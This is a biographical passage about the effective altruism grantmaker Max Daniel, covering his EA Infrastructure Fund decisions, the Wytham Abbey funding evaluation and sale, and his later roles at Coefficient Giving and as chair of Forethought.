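The rates aren't perfectly comparable, since the later two also exclude withdrawn applications. In *May-August 2021*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) admitted that 71% seemed high at first glance. They quickly reviewed their decisions, asked Vollmer to do the same, and concluded that they had been broadly right. Vollmer thought only very few grants might be below the bar. His review was a fairly weak check, because he ran EA Funds and had helped choose the managers.

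They also decided to write shorter reports, because writing took time away from grantmaking. The forum user Ozzie Gooen still thought some of the write-ups were excessive for grants under $4,000, and pointed out that the report had appeared four months after the period it covered. The next report took even longer and appeared in July 2022.

Donations didn't keep up with this growth. The fund expected to give away more than $5 million in 2021, over 2.7 times as much as in 2020, but donors gave only $1.4 million between January and November, down from $1.7 million in the same months of 2020. The managers turned to large funders, which brought in Open Philanthropy's $500,000. So that the two funders wouldn't pay for the same things, the EAIF stopped funding organisations that relied on Open Philanthropy, unless they had a special reason for applying.

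Daniel's largest grant between May and August was $120,000 for the first paid employee of a network for management consultants interested in EA. In the last four months of the year, he evaluated grants of $80,740 for EA Norway and $63,117 for research into whether nonviolent protests are cost-effective. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues attributed the high acceptance rate in those months mainly to the many applications from university groups, which the fund approved more often than others.

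### A second Long-Term Future Fund?

When EA Funds announced the new committee, an anonymous commenter pointed out that everyone on it seemed to be a longtermist. Vollmer replied that far more of the strong applicants had been longtermists, and that he hoped to add managers with other views. Ben Kuhn, a guest manager in the first round, already worked on nearer-term problems.

Michael Plant raised the issue again in the comments on the first report by the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021). He acknowledged that the Happier Lives Institute, which he directed, had received money from the fund and would probably apply again. He saw no sign of a problem so far, but he feared that the EAIF could turn into a second Long-Term Future Fund. Plant thought that if the EAIF had $100,000 left and had to choose between a project that no other fund covered and a better one that another fund could support, it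 must choose the first. He argued that someone who accepts £50 for a guide dog charity shouldn't give it to a malaria charity, even if they think that does more good.

Vollmer thought the example was unrealistic because the fund wasn't that short of money. He would probably split the $100,000 and look for other funders. But he leaned towards letting managers follow their own judgement, since many donors he had spoken to wanted that.

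Daniel argued that overlapping funds were not odd, since people also choose between newspapers that cover some of the same topics and ice cream sellers that share some flavours. A commenter called Larks replied that someone who hates strawberry has little choice if a shop sells only blends. Similarly, Larks argued, donors who want to support only one kind of work need funds that keep it separate, as investors can choose a technology or healthcare fund.

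Daniel accepted that investment funds were a better comparison than his own, but he doubted that anyone could draw clean boundaries in EA. 80,000 Hours, for example, gives general careers advice, but its longtermist views affect which careers it writes about. He also had trouble making sense of a fund for EA infrastructure that excluded longtermist work. This was the weakest part of his reply, because some donors wanted such a fund, and borderline cases don't make the idea meaningless.

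A donor called weeatquince proposed that the EAIF, after making its decisions, ask the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for any grants that suited it better. Daniel thought this would take more time than it seemed, because managers often disagreed about grants, even within one committee, and would want to investigate before endorsing someone else's decision. He estimated that this would take at least another hour in about half the cases.

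The grants don't support Plant's fear. In the first round, weeatquince identified two that seemed to belong in the Long-Term Future Fund: Lohmar's doctorate, which was about longtermism, and $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which connects researchers on extreme risks with British policymakers. Together they made up about 15% of the total.

Between May and August, openly longtermist grants made up roughly 9% of the total. One was $50,000 for computing equipment and support for AI safety experiments, which is hard to describe as infrastructure for EA as a whole. In the last four months of the year, more than a third of the money went to donation websites in Norway, Germany and Sweden and to Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities and was likely to focus on global health and wellbeing policy that year. Only one of the 24 grants Daniel evaluated, $5,000 for a new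 organisation in Israel, went to a project he described as longtermist.

These figures aren't conclusive, because a student group or podcast can lead people towards longtermism even if its grant description doesn't mention it. The managers acknowledged their own longtermist profile when they appointed Peter Wildeford, and thought his interests in global health and animal welfare would complement it. Good Ventures also classed Open Philanthropy's grant to the EAIF as part of its work to grow the community of people trying to improve the long-run future.

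### Giving up university groups

In August 2022, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) stopped accepting most applications from university groups and sent them to Open Philanthropy instead. Daniel and Emma Williamson, who had joined as an assistant fund manager, wrote the explanation. They argued that student organisers strongly influence the movement's culture, so university groups needed a funder with time to think about strategy. Open Philanthropy's longtermist movement-building team had that time, but the EAIF had been short of staff for months.

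The move probably made funding harder to get, since Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68% of such applications, compared with just under 85% at the EAIF. Daniel and Williamson thought the lower rate was probably right, but said they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy because they had done little strategic thinking about student groups.

The EAIF continued to fund city and national groups, projects involving several universities, and any student groups that Open Philanthropy wouldn't consider. Daniel and Williamson expected some drawbacks. Organisers would lose their monthly check-ins, and if one funder made more of the decisions, its mistakes would affect more groups at once. Some applicants might also be more nervous about applying to Open Philanthropy because it controlled so much other funding.

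The new arrangement lasted less than three years. According to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*, the programme closed on 22 July 2025. Coefficient Giving now directs AI safety groups to Kairos and EA groups to CEA, which took EA Funds back at about the time the programme closed.

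## Work for William MacAskill, Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

While making grants for the EAIF, Daniel also worked as chief of staff to William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. MacAskill was writing *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022), a book for general readers in which he argued for longtermism. He started from the thought that written history covers five thousand years, while the future could last for millions or end tomorrow. The book came out on 16 August 2022 and became a *New York Times* bestseller.

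MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research in 2018, as part of CEA, to support academic work on how to do the most good with limited resources. The foundation advertised for a chief of staff who could start between June and September 2021. Daniel very probably got this job, since Open Philanthropy's old staff page, *Max Daniel*, lists the foundation among his past employers. If so, he held it for less than a year and a half.

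The foundation wanted a chief of staff to manage its other staff and contractors, advise MacAskill on strategy, priorities and productivity, and take on odd projects. It advertised separately for an executive assistant to handle scheduling, media and copy-editing. A chief of staff could therefore have done the job without working on the manuscript. Daniel writes that he worked with MacAskill "on" the book, which suggests he had some involvement in it, but it is unclear how much he contributed to the text.

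### Joining Open Philanthropy

Daniel joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. The organization advises donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, on where to give. That same month, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had promised huge sums to work on catastrophic risks, filed for bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar for that work around the time Daniel arrived, so many projects no longer seemed affordable.

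By December 2024 he was a Senior Program Associate on the "global catastrophic risks capacity building" team, which tries to get more capable people working on dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI. He and Emma Williamson had sent the university groups to this team in August 2022, when it had an older name. Claire Zabel ran it from 2018 to 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*.

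Daniel has described one of his evaluations there in detail. It concerned the most controversial building in effective altruism.

### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey is a fifteenth-century manor house outside Oxford. The Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought it in April 2022 as a venue for conferences and workshops. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million, about $23 million, to buy, renovate and run it. The purchase alone cost just under £15 million, according to *Guy Raveh's Quick takes*. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had directed the RSP, proposed the project.

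Buying the house made some practical sense because good venues near Oxford are expensive and fill up early, and organisers lose a lot of time learning their way around a new one. Open Philanthropy expected the net cost to be in the low millions, because Effective Ventures could resell the house and had agreed to do so if it proved poor value.

The purchase still looked terrible to many people inside and outside the movement. When the house went on the market, The Daily Beast's *Charity Boosted by Sam Bankman-Fried Puts $20M Wytham Abbey Up for Sale* accused the movement of "delusional decadence". Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, had not paid for the house, but its promises had made money seem plentiful, so Open Philanthropy had lowered its standards.

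By spring 2024 the project's funding was running out, and Daniel was the main person deciding whether to recommend more. He explained his reasoning in a long comment on Effective Ventures' *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*.

He first considered how the Abbey affected the events held there. Some would have gone ahead elsewhere, so the Abbey only saved their organisers the rent. Others would not have happened without it, for instance because the organisers had nobody to find a venue and arrange the food. The setting may also have improved some events, since people talk more when they stay overnight in a secluded place.

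The amount a funder should pay for such benefits depends on its bar, the minimum good it requires per pound. If a year of events does B units of good and the bar is b units per pound, the funder should spend at most B/b pounds. Suppose the events do a million units of good and cost £700,000 to host. With a bar of one unit per pound, the limit is £1 million and the project passes. If the bar doubles, the limit falls to £500,000 and the same project fails.

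These numbers are invented, but the Abbey failed in this way. Daniel found that its past running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would pay under the new bar. He wrote that the project would have comfortably passed the bar used before November 2022.

He then asked whether the venue would do better in future. There were reasons to expect lower costs and more valuable events. He considered this a much closer call, but he was not optimistic enough to recommend another grant. The number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited which events the house suited. Some organisations might also stay away to avoid being associated with it, or with EA in general.

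Ending the grant left open whether to sell, because another donor might have covered the running costs. But money tied up in a house can't pay for other projects or earn a return elsewhere. Daniel compared the returns on property and shares, looked at how the prices of similar property had risen, and estimated the rent that Effective Ventures was giving up. He also considered whether the money set aside for reducing catastrophic risks was underinvested in assets like the Abbey. He concluded that no realistic outside funder could make up for the cost of keeping the house, and recommended a sale.

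Daniel did not publish any of his figures. Another commenter had roughly estimated the annual cost of ownership at 5% of the property's value, or about $750,000. Spread over twenty retreats, that comes to $37,500 each (the commenter wrote $32,500), whereas four nights in Oxford for 25 people might cost $20,000. On these numbers, the Abbey was worth keeping only if it led to extra events or made the existing ones noticeably better.

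### Did bad publicity decide it?

Before Daniel commented, a forum user called Habryka had argued that the sale made no economic sense because the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a large loss. Habryka said Effective Ventures should at least keep hosting events there until it found a buyer. Habryka thought the real motive was public relations, which went against the movement's principles, and compared the sale to a charity evaluator leaving its best charity off its list because sanitation is too disgusting to attract donors.

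Another commenter asked what was wrong with caring about reputation, given how badly a scandal can damage a movement's ability to do good. Cotton-Barratt, judging by the content of the reply, thought it acceptable for publicity to influence a decision, especially a minor one, but not to drive it.

Habryka had some grounds for suspicion. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had just written that he regretted not objecting to the original grant, because he had failed to see that something people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" would harm many who had nothing to do with it. But Berger also wrote that the grant no longer met the bar for funding, and that this alone didn't trouble him. He argued that a funder whose expected money halves should find that some of its old grants now look too generous.

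Daniel replied that his recommendation came mainly from the cost-effectiveness analysis. He ranked concerns about publicity among the ten most important considerations, but behind the venue's track record, the limits of the building and assumptions about which kinds of event are valuable.

This is a good answer to the charge that nobody had done the calculations, but a weaker one to Habryka's other claim, that a better result would not have changed the decision about the house. Daniel wrote that if the venue had looked more promising, he would have spent more time on how it affected the reputation of Effective Ventures and of EA as a whole. He guessed that these effects would have been a moderately strong reason against funding it.

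He also did not know whether his superiors would have approved a favourable recommendation. He expected them, or possibly Moskovitz and Tuna, to scrutinise it more than usual. He admitted that this expectation had probably affected how much time he spent looking for ways to rescue the project.

The ranking therefore understates how much publicity could have mattered. It covers the effect on the Abbey's own bookings, but Daniel never had to weigh the damage to everyone else, because the project had already failed. His account of what happened is still more convincing than Habryka's, because he did the work himself and volunteered several facts that weaken his case. The commenter who was very probably Cotton-Barratt had also been consulted before the decision, and understood that it was based on a proper cost-benefit analysis.

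Daniel knew the people involved well. Cotton-Barratt was an old colleague from Oxford, and Zabel had handled the original grant while she was on the board of Effective Ventures. These connections would have made his recommendation to close the venue more awkward, so they don't explain it.

### The sale

Both outcomes Habryka had warned about happened. The venue was due to close at the end of April 2024, and Effective Ventures completed the sale on 11 November 2025 for £6 million. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the more exact figure of £5.95 million, from the charity's accounts, and says the buyer is unnamed. The sale price was about £9 million less than the purchase price, a loss of roughly 60% before renovation costs.

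Effective Ventures had lowered the asking price on the advice of property agents. It decided not to wait for the market to recover, which would have meant speculating on the price of country houses. Daniel had given it some advice on how to weigh a faster sale against a higher price, but had not recommended a date. He said his evaluation did not cover how the house was used in the meantime.

Most of the loss came from the purchase, in which Daniel had no known part. But the low sale price affects his argument about tied-up capital, because a sale frees only what a buyer will pay. A 5% return is £750,000 a year on £15 million but £300,000 on £6 million. If Daniel expected a price close to the original, he overestimated the benefit of selling. The comparison between running costs and events doesn't depend on the sale price, so Open Philanthropy would have had reason to stop funding the venue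 anyway.

Daniel called it "a tragic story" in which a well-run project fell below the bar because of events beyond the control of those involved. Effective Ventures quoted most of this approvingly when it announced the sale. Daniel's description is a little too kind. Nobody at the Abbey caused FTX's collapse, but the commenter who was probably Cotton-Barratt admitted underestimating staff and maintenance costs, and wrote that there had been fewer excellent events than hoped. The same commenter thought the venue was improving, and that keeping it might look unwise in 2026 but wise by the early 2030s.

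Effective Ventures said the proceeds would go to high-impact charities, including itself. It has been turning its projects into independent organisations and plans to close.

### From chief of staff to Short Timelines

Daniel next became chief of staff of the whole organisation, probably in 2025. He was still in the capacity-building team in December 2024, and his page at the research group Forethought, *Max Daniel*, gives his new title under the name Open Philanthropy. The organisation became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. An older version of his forum profile, Max_Daniel, lists him as "Coefficient Giving's Chief of Staff", so he kept the job for at least a short time after the name change.

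His exact duties are unclear, but that same November Coefficient Giving advertised three similar jobs, each attached to a single team or division. In its *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, a chief of staff advises a senior manager on strategy, sets priorities with them, runs important projects and stands in for them at meetings. The role sounds a lot like the job Daniel had done for MacAskill.

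By April 2026 he had become a Senior Program Officer on the Short Timelines Special Projects team, again working under Zabel, who leads it. Moritz von Knebel has been the team's chief of staff since May 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Moritz von Knebel*.

The team was new in late 2025. "Timelines" are estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive. The team works on projects that would be especially useful if it arrives soon, before most of the people who will have to deal with it understand how fast AI is advancing. It both finds projects and sets them up, and tries to do so quickly. Coefficient Giving gave applicants examples of the work, with little detail about the projects themselves. They might send a proposal to fifteen experts on AI strategy and rewrite it in response, or help decide which of two large projects to pursue in the next quarter. Coefficient Giving warned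 them that the work would probably be unprecedented and poorly defined.

Coefficient Giving has much more money to grant than Daniel had at the EAIF. In its spring 2026 hiring post, it said it planned to make around $1 billion in grants against global catastrophic risks that year, with the average grantmaker responsible for $10 million or more. The entire EAIF committee approved about $5.4 million in its three rounds of 2021. It is unclear how much of the $1 billion goes through the Short Timelines team or through Daniel.

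Someone can prepare for transformative AI to arrive early because the consequences would be serious and few others are ready, even if they don't think it likely. The job therefore isn't evidence of Daniel's own forecasts, or of whether he has revised the 20% chance he once gave for transformative AI this century.

### Chair of Forethought

Daniel also chairs Forethought, a non-profit company in Oxford that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. The group's main expectation, set out in *About us*, is that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress could take only years. It works on what would follow, including automated armies, how to share the new wealth and what rights to give digital minds. The last topic is close to the worry about suffering machines that Daniel raised in Boston in 2017.

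The name is confusing because Daniel used to work for the Forethought Foundation. The forum wiki's entry *Forethought Foundation* treats the two as separate organisations, both founded or co-founded by MacAskill, and says the foundation closed in 2024. The new group started in mid-2024. It took over some of the foundation's legal and administrative arrangements, but not its fellowships, and its founders reused the name because they couldn't find one they liked better. The foundation promoted academic research on global priorities in general, while the new group employs its own researchers and focuses on AI.

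Max Dalton directs Forethought, and Daniel is not on its staff. Daniel was probably its chair before November 2025, since his page on Forethought's site still calls Coefficient Giving by its old name, Open Philanthropy. Forethought says private individuals fund it. If it applied for a grant from Coefficient Giving, Daniel would have a clear conflict of interest.
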